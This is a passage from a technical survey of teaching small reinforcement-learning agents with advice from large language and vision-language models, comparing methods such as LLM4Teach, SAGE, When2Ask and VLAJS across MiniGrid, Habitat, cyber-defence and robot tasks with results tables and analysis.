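Zhou and colleagues think the student's policy becomes temporarily unstable when the teacher's guidance ends, and that a period of weak guidance helps it adjust. The schedules fit this explanation. The two schedules that decline linearly to zero spend only the last 10 or 20 rounds below 0.1, while the successful schedule stays at 0.1 for 1,000 rounds. During that time, the student can use the reward to correct the teacher's mistakes, while the advice still discourages it from drifting away from what works. The constant schedule provides plenty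 of weak guidance, but the student probably never opens the door often enough to learn from the reward.

The other students had a long time to recover, since the runs continued to 20,000 rounds, but without a teacher they were learning by the same method as Zhou and colleagues' plain PPO baseline, which hardly ever solved the task. So a student that has not learned to succeed by the time $\lambda$ reaches zero is in almost the same position as one that never had a teacher.

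This comparison covers only one task, and Zhou and colleagues do not state how many training runs each schedule had. They suggest setting $i_1$ to the round in which the distillation loss stops falling, and $i_2$ to twice that. In Habitat they lowered $\lambda$ from 10 to 0.1 over the first five million iterations and removed it at ten million. Their published curves end there, so they include no period of learning from reward alone.

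*ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on ALFWorld with small language models as students. The teachers were larger language models already trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning, whereas LLM4Teach used general chat models. ATOD gradually lowers the weight on imitation to a small value while raising the weight on reward. A student with 1.7 billion parameters reached a success rate of 31.3 per cent when trained on reward alone, 72.7 per cent on imitation alone and 80.5 per cent with ATOD, compared with 76.6 per cent for the teacher. Switching abruptly from imitation to reward halfway through training did worse than ATOD.

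ATOD also concentrates imitation on certain turns, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of gradual fading. The success rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that there were 128 test games and that ATOD won ten more of them than imitation alone did. Still, success rose quickly and then levelled off under imitation alone, while it improved slowly under reward alone, and this pattern makes fading worthwhile.

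### Carrying out the teacher's action

In LLM4Teach, good advice has no effect on the current episode. The student has to learn to follow it, which may take many rounds, before the agent opens the door and collects a reward. In SAGE, the agent makes the teacher's move immediately, so if the teacher can get through the room, the agent may succeed in the first episode.

This has two disadvantages. The agent has to wait for the teacher's answer before it can move, whereas LLM4Teach can collect states and query the teacher in bulk. The teacher's mistakes also have real consequences, which matters if the agent is a physical robot.

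Following the teacher's advice also produces off-policy data, which comes from actions that the student's own policy did not choose. PPO is not designed for such data, in which a move that the student would make once in a hundred visits to a state may appear every time. PPO also limits how much one batch can change an action's probability. With SAGE's settings, it stops reinforcing an action once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. If the student gave the teacher's move a probability of 0.01, reinforcement would stop at 0.012, and at that rate the move would need about 22 batches to reach 0.5.

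Bonetta and colleagues therefore split the data. PPO updates the policy only on the steps where the student chose the action. On the teacher's steps, the student learns by behavioural cloning, which makes it more likely to choose the same action in the same state:

$$L_{BC} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

This equals the KL divergence from a teacher that gives its chosen action a probability of 1. A student that gives that action a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61.

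SAGE also trains a value function to predict the future reward from each state. It uses every step for this training, whether the teacher or the student chose the action, because the rewards are real either way and the teacher's moves may produce the only successful episodes early in training.

Training can use the value function to check the teacher's advice against results. Bonetta and colleagues multiply the cloning loss for each action by $\exp(\hat{A}_t / 0.5)$, where $\hat{A}_t$ is the action's estimated advantage. An advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of 2.7, and −0.5 gives 0.37. The weight never reaches zero, so the student still imitates bad advice, but less strongly.

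The table compares versions of SAGE with and without these parts. The numbers are peak returns averaged over three training runs. In the game CardMaze, the agent must pick the card of the right suit five times in a row. The perfect teacher is a rule-based program.

| Version | FrozenLake | CardMaze | Fetch | GoToDoor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cloning | 0.103 | 1.000 | 0.122 | 0.147 | 0.688 |
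| Plain cloning | 0.180 | 0.977 | 0.112 | 0.160 | 0.670 |
| No cloning | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| No cloning, perfect teacher | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO without a teacher | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.945 |

Weighting made no consistent difference. Bonetta and colleagues point out that the value function provides little information before the first successes, so all the weights start out roughly equal and the student clones good and bad advice alike. They now regard weighting as optional.

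Removing cloning ruined performance, even with a perfect teacher. In LavaGap, the student did far worse than PPO with no teacher. This is probably because PPO doesn't learn from the teacher's moves. An untrained student chooses almost at random, so it is uncertain everywhere and the teacher makes nearly every move. Without cloning, almost nothing trains the student's policy, so it stays uncertain and the teacher keeps acting for it until testing, when the student must act alone.

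The strength of cloning matters too. In CardMaze, the average return was 1.000 at the standard cloning weight, 0.663 when Bonetta and colleagues halved it, and 0.800 when they doubled it.

### Following the teacher at every step

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went further in a simulated company network that an agent defends against an attacker. Their teacher is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on cybersecurity text, and their student has 64,910 parameters. During distillation, the software masks the student's policy by setting the probability of every action except the teacher's to zero:

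$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the teacher's action},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This mask controls what the agent does, whereas masking the distillation loss removes a state from imitation. The agent therefore performs as well as its teacher from the first episode, but this mask doesn't change the student's parameters, so Tholl and colleagues add the same cloning loss that SAGE uses. SAGE lets the student act whenever its confidence is fairly high, but Tholl and colleagues' student chooses no actions on its own until distillation ends after 240 episodes.

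After training stopped, the student still performed at its teacher's level. It did better than a PPO agent trained from scratch, whose average did not settle above the student's in 50,000 episodes.

Tholl and colleagues also trained a version that gradually shifted from the teacher to the reward, as LLM4Teach does. It started well, then declined until it was no better than the PPO agent. They tried seven remedies, including extra training for the value function, lower learning rates and soft advice, and none consistently beat the teacher. One remedy multiplied the teacher's weight by 0.99 at each interval. The weight therefore stayed low for a long time, much like the hold in LLM4Teach's schedule, but this only slowed the decline.

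The paper suggests that performance fell because the reward favours a different policy from the teacher's. But performance is measured by that same reward, so a conflict between two goals cannot fully explain why learning from the reward made the agent worse at collecting it. PPO must also have failed to move from the teacher's policy to one that scored at least as well. In ColoredDoorKey, the teacher alone was much weaker than the policy the agent could eventually learn from reward, so there was more to gain from fading the teacher out. When the teacher is already better than any policy PPO finds, it may be better to stop after imitation.

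*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) describes a system called ULTRA, which starts with a partly trained agent. GPT-4o reads records of the agent's past episodes, picks out the states that mattered most, and suggests a better action for each, which the software stores in a table. When the agent meets one of these states in further training, it carries out the stored action. PPO trains the agent on all the steps together, without separating the advised actions from the agent's own.

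In the game Pong, the agent's score rose from 0.3 to 0.4 with the suggested actions, to 0.5 with extra rewards from the language model instead, and to 0.8 with both. The gain from actions alone is smaller than the 0.2 variation between runs. Tan, Yan and Yang did not test a version with cloning, so it is unclear whether the mixed data held the agent back. A table helps only when a stored state comes up again, which is much more likely on Pong's grid than for a robot with continuously changing joint angles.

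### Asking when the student is uncertain

SAGE consults the teacher when the student's policy is spread over many actions. It measures this by the policy's entropy, divided by the highest possible value:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\ln |A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the student always picks the same action and 1 if it picks evenly among all of them. If $\hat{H}$ is above a threshold, the teacher chooses the move.

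The entropy threshold for a query was 0.75 in most environments. In MiniGrid, which has seven actions, a student evenly split between two of them has a normalised entropy of only 0.36. With four equally likely actions it is 0.71, still too low to trigger a query. SAGE therefore lets the student act on its own well before it has settled on a move. If the student favours one action and the rest are equally likely, it stops asking once the most likely action reaches a probability of about 0.57.

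| Environment | Threshold | Calls to the teacher | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 0.75 | 1,160 | 1.2% |
| GoToDoor | 0.75 | 1,462 | 1.5% |
| FrozenLake | 0.75 | 1,708 | 1.7% |
| LavaGap | 0.75 | 2,042 | 2.0% |
| Fetch | 0.75 | 2,718 | 2.7% |
| CardMaze | 0.25 | 13,251 | 13.3% |
| ALFWorld | 0.25 | 10,118 | 26.9% |

The first six environments had 100,000 training steps and ALFWorld had about 40,000. Bonetta and colleagues attribute CardMaze's higher rate to its greater variety of states. Its lower threshold must also contribute, because with four actions and a threshold of 0.25, the student keeps asking until it gives its preferred action a probability of about 0.93.

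In most environments, more than half of the calls came well before the midpoint of training. In ALFWorld they came at an almost steady rate, so the student was still uncertain when training ended.

These percentages count only calls to the model, so they leave out steps on which SAGE reused a stored answer. The teacher may therefore have controlled a considerably larger share of the steps, especially in small grids where states repeat often. Reuse saves money, but it also repeats any wrong answer each time the student returns to the same state.

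A method that asks at every step would make 100,000 calls in the same training time, between 7.5 and 86 times as many as SAGE. LLM4Teach, with its roughly 720,000 prompts, would benefit most from this kind of gate, but it would lose the advice for every state in which the student was already confident.

### Learning when to ask

When2Ask doesn't use a fixed threshold. Hu and colleagues train a small network to choose between two actions at every step, asking the language model for a new plan or continuing with the current one. It maximises

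$$\sum_t \Big[\gamma^t r_t - c \cdot \mathbf{1}\big(\text{the agent asks and the plan stays the same}\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $c$ is a penalty and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A query costs nothing if it changes the plan. The network receives the difference between the latest observation and the one before, which encourages it to ask when something new comes into view.

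Hu and colleagues compared this with three simple rules on ColoredDoorKey.

| When the agent asks | Queries per episode | Steps per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an option ends | 2.01 | 75.5 | 43% |
| At every step | 61.96 | 62.0 | 49% |
| At random, on half of the steps | 23.75 | 44.6 | 81% |
| When2Ask | 3.29 | 47.9 | 83% |

Asking at every step keeps the plan up to date, but it fails because each new plan replaces the old one even when the old one was going well. In the scene with the purple key, the agent therefore restarts the same plan each time it turns to put the key down.

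Asking less often breaks this loop, even if the agent chooses when to ask at random. Suppose the agent needs two steps in a row without a query to finish the manoeuvre. An agent that always asks never gets them, but one that asks on a random half of the steps has a one in four chance with any given pair and gets them after six steps on average. When2Ask can learn not to ask in such scenes because it misses the final reward when it restarts the plan.

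An agent that asks only when an option ends often runs out of time, because while exploring it scans the rest of the room even after it has seen the right key and the door.

When2Ask's success rate is only two points higher than that of random asking, so its main benefit on this task is that it makes about a seventh as many queries. In an easier task with one key, it succeeded every time with 4.24 queries, compared with 25.78 for asking at every step. In a task with moving obstacles, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time with 6.94 queries, while asking at every step succeeded 94 per cent of the time with 39.49.

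Timing mattered much more in Habitat, where the robot had to pick up an object and put it in the kitchen sink. When2Ask completed 35.6 per cent of trials with about eight queries each. The agent that asked only when an option ended completed 2.0 per cent, and the one that asked at random completed 1.2 per cent with almost 300 queries. In one failure, the robot drove to the end of its route and stopped where it could no longer see the apple. When2Ask interrupted the drive while the apple was in view. Random asking may have failed because the robot resets its arm every time it changes options. These figures are from the best of ten trained policies, so a typical one would do worse.

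### Asking after training

When2Ask still needs the language model after training, because it learns when to ask but not how to act, such as what to do with a key. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) added a system called ASK to PPO agents already trained on FrozenLake, and it also needs a language model after training.

| System | When the teacher is consulted | What the student learns | Queries after training |
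|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Teach | Every state visited, until $\lambda$ is zero | To act | None |
| SAGE | High entropy | To act | None |
| Tholl and colleagues | Every step for 240 episodes | To act | None |
| When2Ask | When a learned policy decides to ask | When to ask | A few per episode |
| ASK | High uncertainty | Nothing further | Up to one per step |

When2Ask makes 3.29 queries per episode after training. At that rate, it would reach the 720,000 prompts that LLM4Teach uses in training after about 219,000 episodes, not counting the queries it made while learning. An agent that will run for far fewer episodes may therefore need fewer queries in total with When2Ask, provided it can reach the model and wait for an answer.

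ASK estimates uncertainty by running the student's network 100 times on the same observation, each time with a random 20 per cent of its units switched off. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a language model receives the positions of the agent and the goal, the type of each nearby tile and the student's suggested move. The language model's answer then replaces that move. Monteiro and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

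ASK did not consistently improve performance on new maps of the size the student had trained on. On the largest maps, the student alone averaged a reward of 0.79 out of 1. The models that matched this almost never changed the student's move, while a 3-billion-parameter model that changed it more often lowered the average to 0.71.

The results were very different when students trained on 8-by-8 maps had to cross smaller ones. The table shows the average reward.

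| Model advising the student | 4×4 maps | 7×7 maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 3 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 32 billion | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 72 billion | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that this kind of help requires a model with at least 32 billion parameters. That figure applies to one family of models from 2024 and one prompt, and the good result at 1.5 billion shows that size isn't the only factor.

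On these smaller maps, the student's uncertainty was above the threshold at every step, so ASK always consulted the language model instead of doing so selectively. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of student and model, because language models acting alone scored near zero on test maps, but those maps were the original size. The student's own suggestions were no help on the smaller maps, so the large models were probably responsible for most of the success. Showing that the student still contributed would require testing the same models and prompt on the small maps without the student's suggestion.

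### When the student is confident and wrong

A gate based on uncertainty can stop the student from asking for help after it has learned a mistake. Suppose the teacher misreads the map and recommends walking towards a hole. The student clones the move, its entropy in that state falls, and it stops asking. Bonetta and colleagues warn about this problem, noting that a policy can become more confident without getting better at the task.

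A teacher that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous here than an erratic one, because consistent bad advice quickly concentrates the student's probabilities and the student stops asking. Contradictory advice tends to keep the probabilities spread out, so the student continues to ask.

The reward can still correct the mistake if the student tries other actions, which is an argument for a high threshold. A MiniGrid student that stops asking when the probability of its most likely action reaches 0.57 still tries something else on 43 per cent of visits. A CardMaze student that keeps asking until 0.93 then tries each alternative only about 2.5 per cent of the time, so it will take much longer to discover a better one.

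Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, for example when two exits are equally good. A low threshold will then trigger queries the student doesn't need.

Repeated runs of the network, as in ASK, can tell these cases apart. If every run splits evenly between left and right, the runs agree and the choice is simply open. If half of them firmly choose left and half firmly choose right, the student has not learned what to do. Monteiro and colleagues calculate one number for each kind of uncertainty, but then add them together. The sum is exactly the entropy of the averaged policy,

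$$U_{\text{disagreement}} + U_{\text{ambiguity}} = H(\bar{p}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the action probabilities over all runs. Both examples give 0.69 nats, so ASK's gate treats them alike. A gate that used only the disagreement between runs would ask in the second case and not in the first. Neither version would catch a student that has thoroughly learned a mistake, because all the runs would agree on it.

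Comparing the student with the teacher does catch it. ATOD scores each turn of an episode from 0 to 1 for disagreement with the teacher, $d$, and for the student's uncertainty, $h$, and weights imitation by

$$w = 1 - (1-d)(1-h).$$

A turn where the student is certain ($h = 0$) but completely disagrees with its teacher ($d = 1$) gets the full weight of 1, while weighting by uncertainty alone would give it zero. Late in an episode, by contrast, ATOD's students often seemed to agree with the teacher but were still unsure, possibly because earlier mistakes had left both models in a confusing position.

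Measuring disagreement requires the teacher's answer, so it cannot reduce the number of queries. It suits LLM4Teach, which already has an answer for every state. SAGE could compromise by querying the teacher on a random 1 per cent of the steps where the student is confident. In Fetch, that would add fewer than 1,000 calls to the existing 2,718. A state that the student visits 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one check. These checks would expose the student's own mistakes, but not those it copied from the teacher, since a frozen model would probably give the same wrong answer.

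## What the trained students achieve

### LLM4Teach's final results

Zhou and colleagues ran each finished agent 1,000 times on every MiniGrid task and 100 times in Habitat. They compared the student with the teacher alone, PPO trained from scratch, and a hierarchical reinforcement-learning agent. The hierarchical agent has the same ready-made options as the teacher but no language model, so it must learn from reward when each is useful. The table shows success rates, with average returns in brackets.

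| Task | PPO from scratch | Options, no language model | Teacher alone | LLM4Teach student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoorKey | 10.1% (0.05) | 96.0% (0.70) | 100.0% (0.87) | 96.4% (0.81) |
| LavaDoorKey | 5.0% (0.00) | 85.1% (0.63) | 54.6% (0.48) | 90.9% (0.75) |
| ColoredDoorKey | 6.6% (0.03) | 95.8% (0.74) | 46.8% (0.40) | 94.0% (0.78) |
| DivergedDoorKey | 1.9% (0.01) | 98.0% (0.59) | 37.2% (0.19) | 93.1% (0.53) |
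| Habitat | 0% (−6.72) | 12% (−1.51) | 62% (2.18) | 69% (2.39) |

In MiniGrid's ColoredDoorKey task, the student succeeded twice as often as its teacher, ChatGLM-turbo, and in DivergedDoorKey it succeeded two and a half times as often. These results are dated, because ChatGLM-turbo is a 2023 model and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with coloured keys. In SimpleDoorKey, even ChatGLM-turbo never failed, and it needed 22 steps on average while the student needed 30.

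Comparing the student with the hierarchical agent better shows what the language model contributed. In ColoredDoorKey, the options alone raised the success rate from 6.6 to 95.8 per cent, and adding a language model brought no further gain. The LLM4Teach student succeeded more often than the hierarchical agent in LavaDoorKey, less often in DivergedDoorKey, and about equally often in the other two tasks. The student's returns were somewhat higher in three of the four tasks because it took fewer steps. The teacher therefore mainly helped MiniGrid students learn faster, and didn't consistently raise the performance they could reach. The hierarchical agent needed more than 10,000 rounds of training, while LLM4Teach's teacher had no influence after round 2,000.

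Much of the final performance is due to the people who wrote the options. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a language model could list the basic skills a robot needs, but someone would still have to program or train each one.

In Habitat the hierarchical agent reached only 12 per cent, so the teacher made a much larger difference there. Training stopped after ten million iterations, and the hierarchical agent might have caught up with more training. The student's lead over its teacher is uncertain because, with 100 tests each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, as large as the difference.

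The paper gives two returns for the teacher alone in ColoredDoorKey, 0.52 in the text and 0.40 in the table. A success in MiniGrid earns at most 1, so an average return of 0.52 requires a success rate of at least 52 per cent, but the table reports 46.8 per cent. The two returns must therefore come from different sets of test runs. The learning curves use 500 test runs and the table uses 1,000, but a gap of 0.12 is too large to be sampling noise. The student's return is higher than either figure for the teacher.

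### SAGE and its rivals

SAGE's students have no ready-made options, so their scores depend more directly on the advice. Bonetta and colleagues trained most agents for 100,000 steps, with Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher. They also tested LVLM2P, in which the teacher writes out probabilities, and DAgger, an older imitation method. Their DAgger teacher labels every state the student visits with an action, and the student copies the labels without learning from reward. Because DAgger queries the teacher at every step, they ran it for only 25,000 steps.

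The table shows the best return from each training run, averaged over three runs. Using the best return makes methods with erratic scores look better than they are. A perfect score is 10 in EZPoints and at most 1 elsewhere.

| Method | FrozenLake | EZPoints | CardMaze | Fetch | GoToDoor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a teacher | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.945 |
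| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 0.117 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.310 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| SAGE | 0.103 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.122 | 0.147 | 0.688 |
| LVLM2P | 0.000 | −2.868 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| DAgger | 0.007 | −3.970 | 0.993 | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| SAGE, random teacher | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.115 | 0.000 |
| SAGE, perfect teacher | 0.697 | 10.000 | 0.663 | 0.456 | 0.268 | 0.945 |

SAGE's only clear win is in CardMaze, where neither PPO nor the teacher alone made meaningful progress. Its leads over PPO in Fetch and GoToDoor are small given only three runs, and its FrozenLake score varied between runs by more than its average. In Fetch, the teacher alone did much better than the student it trained. SAGE scored higher in all six environments than a method that used the same vision-language model to compare moments of play and turned its preferences into a reward.

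All four scores were poor in Bonetta and colleagues' ALFWorld test, which they describe as exploratory. With Gemma 3-27B as the teacher and about 40,000 steps, SAGE's student scored 0.150, PPO 0.111 and the teacher alone 0.108. When a planning program replaced Gemma as the teacher, the student scored 0.100, although the planner itself does not always finish the task.

With a perfect teacher, SAGE can help a student learn tasks that it would not learn alone. After five million steps, unaided PPO scored only 0.003 in FrozenLake, 0.000 in EZPoints and 0.007 in CardMaze, while students taught by the rule-based program scored 0.997, 10.000 and 1.000. Their lower CardMaze score at 100,000 steps, 0.663, probably means that two runs succeeded and one failed, because the spread between runs was very large. Bonetta and colleagues did not repeat the long runs with a vision-language model because of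 the cost, so these final scores have only been shown with a teacher that never errs.

Even with a perfect teacher and five million steps, the student reached only 0.470 in Fetch and 0.283 in GoToDoor. Both tasks name a target in words, such as the colour of the door to approach. According to the published settings, only the ALFWorld student has a component for reading text. If the other students never received the sentence that names the target, they had to guess. GoToDoor has four doors, so a student that walked to a random one would succeed about a quarter of the time, which is close to what the students achieved. This explanation is inferred from the settings, and Bonetta and colleagues don't discuss it. If it is right, the two scores are low more because the students lacked information than because of any weakness in the advice.

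LVLM2P did far better in its original tests than in this comparison. Lee and colleagues used Gemini-1.5-Flash, which succeeded about 96 per cent of the time when acting alone in four MiniGrid tasks. With its advice, PPO needed 2.56 times fewer samples on average to reach the same return, and A2C, another standard algorithm, needed 2.86 times fewer. When Bonetta and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B alone in LavaGap, it scored only 0.083. Qwen is the newer model, so the prompts or the versions of the tasks probably matter too. Lee and colleagues' example prompt asks for probabilities over three movements, while SAGE's MiniGrid prompts list seven actions. Lee and colleagues' main result is again faster learning. In LavaGap, PPO reached a return of 0.91 both with and without advice, but it took 5,260 samples with advice and about 11,000 without.

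### Why a teacher that fails alone can still teach

Bonetta and colleagues repeated the experiments with Gemma 3-27B as the teacher.

| Agent | FrozenLake | EZPoints | CardMaze | Fetch | GoToDoor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B alone | 0.000 | −3.400 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Its SAGE student | 0.127 | 10.000 | 1.000 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

In EZPoints, Gemma did worse than Qwen when each played alone, yet Gemma's student played perfectly and Qwen's student scored zero. Bonetta and colleagues conclude that a model's own score does not predict how well it teaches, as long as its advice contains something useful about the task. They don't trace how Gemma's student succeeded, but it may have had to find only part of the formula by itself. A correct formula takes four moves, such as 10, plus, 2, equals. With 13 possible actions, an agent picking at random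 has a one in 28,561 chance of producing a particular four-move sequence. A teacher that reliably gets the first three moves right but always fails on the fourth will never win alone. A student that follows it for three moves and tries something different on the fourth will find the answer after about 13 attempts, and the reward then teaches it the whole sequence.

Average return is also a poor measure of how much a student can learn from a teacher. EZPoints penalises illegal moves, so a teacher that makes none but never completes a formula scores zero. A teacher that often builds most of a formula and then makes an illegal move scores lower, but a student can learn more from it.

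The CardMaze results suggest a second explanation, which doesn't involve reward. The agent needs five correct picks in a row, and one mistake resets its progress. Qwen scored 0.000 alone, but the DAgger student, which learned only from Qwen's labels, scored 0.993, so the labels must have been right fairly often. Suppose a teacher picks the right card 60 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. It would get five in a row in only about 8 per cent of attempts ($0.6^5 \approx 0.08$). A student trained on thousands of its answers can learn that matching the suit is the most common choice, and if it then always takes its most likely action, it will be right every time. Training can average out mistakes that vary from one state to the next, but not a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

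A teacher may also be good at only part of a task. In FrozenLake, Gemma's moves often brought the agent closer to the goal, but the agent never reached it. An agent that starts exploring near the goal has a much better chance of finding it than one that starts on the far side of the map.

### Cyber defence

Two papers on defending computer networks test a weaker and a stronger teacher. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on security text to advise a student agent in a simulated network of 13 computers. The model had scored only 45.5 out of 100 on the paper's test questions about such networks. With soft advice that faded out over the first 64 episodes, the student started at an average reward of about 55, compared with 25 for an agent trained with PPO from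 scratch. The student reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner, but final performance was about the same.

In their 2026 experiments, Tholl and colleagues improved the prompt until the same model averaged about 70 when acting alone, about 35 per cent more than with the old prompt. This time, a student that moved on to learning from reward got worse, falling back to PPO's level. PPO would explain both results if it tends to settle at roughly the same level whatever the teacher, because it would then improve a weak teacher's student and worsen a strong teacher's. This is only a plausible reading, since the second paper used a modified version of the simulator.

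Pure imitation also generally worked on the nine other networks tested, which had between 4 and 12 computers, and the students' results varied less between runs than PPO's. But PPO overtook the student after about 700 episodes on the network with seven computers, and matched it by about episode 1,250 on four others. Copying a teacher gives only a temporary advantage on networks where an agent can learn a good defence that quickly from reward alone.

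### Robot control

In robotics the teacher is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, used such models to advise a PPO student on tasks such as lifting a cube and standing a peg upright. Their system, VLAJS, penalises only a difference in direction between the student's movement $x$ and the teacher's suggestion $y$:

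$$\ell(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

If the teacher suggests moving 2 cm to the left and the student moves 0.5 cm to the left, the loss is zero. Moving at a right angle to the suggestion gives a loss of 1, and moving in the opposite direction gives a loss of 2. The student never carries out the teacher's movements, and the advice stops permanently once the student's reward has started to rise.

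The main teacher succeeded in about 40 per cent of attempts on its own. Averaged over nine versions of the tasks, VLAJS students succeeded 78.1 per cent of the time at a fixed cut-off in training, which differs by task, compared with 34.2 per cent for unaided PPO. The gap is smaller when success is averaged over all of training, with VLAJS at 78.4 per cent and PPO at 61.8 per cent. In one cube-lifting task, for example, PPO was at 0 per cent at the cut-off but averaged 59.6 per cent over all of training, so it must have learned the task soon afterwards. On another task, PPO never succeeded, while VLAJS reached 65.9 per cent.

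Teachers with success rates of 10 and 40 per cent both sped up learning here, and Moroncelli and colleagues conclude that the teacher's success rate isn't critical. Even a poor teacher can point a student in roughly the right direction. The results were very different on four longer tasks, where the student kept matching the teacher's exact movements throughout training. Students of the 10 per cent teacher succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time and students of the 40 per cent teacher 40.3 per cent, while PPO stayed at zero. The near match with the teachers' own rates may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect of a student that only copies.

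On a physical robot arm, the VLAJS student lifted a cube in 70 per cent of trials and completed a pick-and-place task in 80 per cent, compared with 47 and 40 per cent for the teacher. With about 20 trials each, only the second difference is large enough to be convincing. The student also had better information, because it received the positions of objects from a separate detector, while the teacher worked from camera images and failed when, for example, a human hand entered the scene.

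Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, used a general-purpose model, GPT-5, as the adviser. Their system, VARL, requested only 1,500 suggestions in a training run of up to 500,000 steps, and usually stopped using them after step 30,000. Its students still learned faster than students trained with the same algorithm but no advice, especially where the only reward came from an event such as a drawer opening. Starting from scratch, a physical robot arm needed about 3,000 interactions to learn to reach a target, and 30,000 to 50,000 to learn to push a cube to a chosen spot. Wu and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5 controls the robots by itself, so it is unclear whether the students surpassed it.

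A student that never learns from reward is unlikely to surpass its teacher. In *TILDE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is π0.5, a large robot model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The students are also large networks, so this is a borderline case of a small policy with a large teacher. The best students scored 77.8 out of 100 on folding a cloth, 86.1 on picking up pens and 75.0 on picking up drinks, below the teacher's 87.5, 87.0 and 79.2. Students that learned from the human demonstrations alone scored 20.8, 37.0 and 16.7.

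In simulation, Lu and colleagues also varied when the teacher took over from a struggling student. When it took over 50 steps earlier than their method recommends, it rescued 78 per cent of episodes instead of 55 per cent. But students trained on these earlier rescues succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for those trained on rescues at the recommended point. The early rescues looked too much like the demonstrations the student already had, while the later, harder ones contained more that was new to it.

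### When advice makes the student worse

Advice helps little when the student would learn anyway. PPO solves LavaGap without help, scoring 0.945. Qwen's advice lowered the score to 0.688, and advice from Gemma or a random teacher lowered it to zero. The student also loses practice at acting on its own while a bad teacher is in control.

Consistently wrong advice can do more damage than random advice. In GoToDoor, PPO scored 0.131, the random teacher's student 0.115, and Gemma's student 0.010. Random suggestions largely cancel out when the student copies them, but Gemma's errors about the MiniGrid actions push the student the same way every time.

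Good advice can also hurt if the student has to follow it too closely. In one version of the peg task, VLAJS students succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time at the cut-off, compared with 16.9 per cent for unaided PPO. When Moroncelli and colleagues kept the same teacher but penalised students for any difference from its exact movements, the rate was 0.3 per cent. The teacher's movements are too coarse for a controller that corrects itself many times a second, so copying their size was a mistake even when their direction was right. Wu and colleagues also found that success fell when they gave the advice too much weight, as did Lee and colleagues.

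Hard advice caused harm more slowly in the 2025 cyber-defence experiments by Tholl and colleagues. After 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher's single recommendations, the student gave one action a probability of 99.96 per cent, so it would try another action about once in 2,500 visits to a state. An agent that had learned from reward for 100 episodes gave its most likely action a probability of 22 per cent. The student's results later became unstable, particularly between episodes 5,200 and 6,600. Soft advice from the same model led to faster learning once the teacher was gone.

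### Inherited habits

Learning from reward removes a bad habit the student copied from its teacher only if the habit lowers the reward. Suppose two ways of crossing a room earn the same return, and the teacher always recommends the riskier one. The student learns the risky route by imitation. Once the weight on imitating the teacher reaches zero, both routes have the same advantage, so training on reward doesn't push the student toward the safer one.

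In Zhou and colleagues' Habitat experiment, the reward function deducts 10 points if the force of a collision exceeds a limit and 0.005 points for every step. Brushing against furniture with less force carries no penalty, while a 20-step detour to avoid it loses the robot 0.1 points. A student whose teacher brushed against furniture to save steps would keep doing so, and the reward would encourage it.

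Bonetta and colleagues warn that SAGE may pass on a model's biases or unsafe behaviour when flawed advice happens to end in success. Weighting the advice by its results can't prevent this, because the results look good. They recommend testing any student before deployment, especially in safety-critical uses. Tholl and colleagues give a similar warning about a teacher's hallucinations and poor decisions. Neither paper measures how much a student inherits these faults.

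The cyber-defence work contains an example of a bias that could have spread to a student. The teacher kept prioritising computers with "enterprise" in their names over the more important operational server, against the prompt's instructions. Tholl and colleagues replaced the names with neutral labels, but the model then favoured computers listed first in the prompt, so they put the most important ones first. They noticed these habits because they could read the language model's answers. A student outputs only action probabilities, so the same bias would be much harder to spot after training. One way to look for it would be to train several students with different teachers, or with none, and compare behaviour that the reward ignores, such as how close each student walks to the lava.

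### The teachers tested so far

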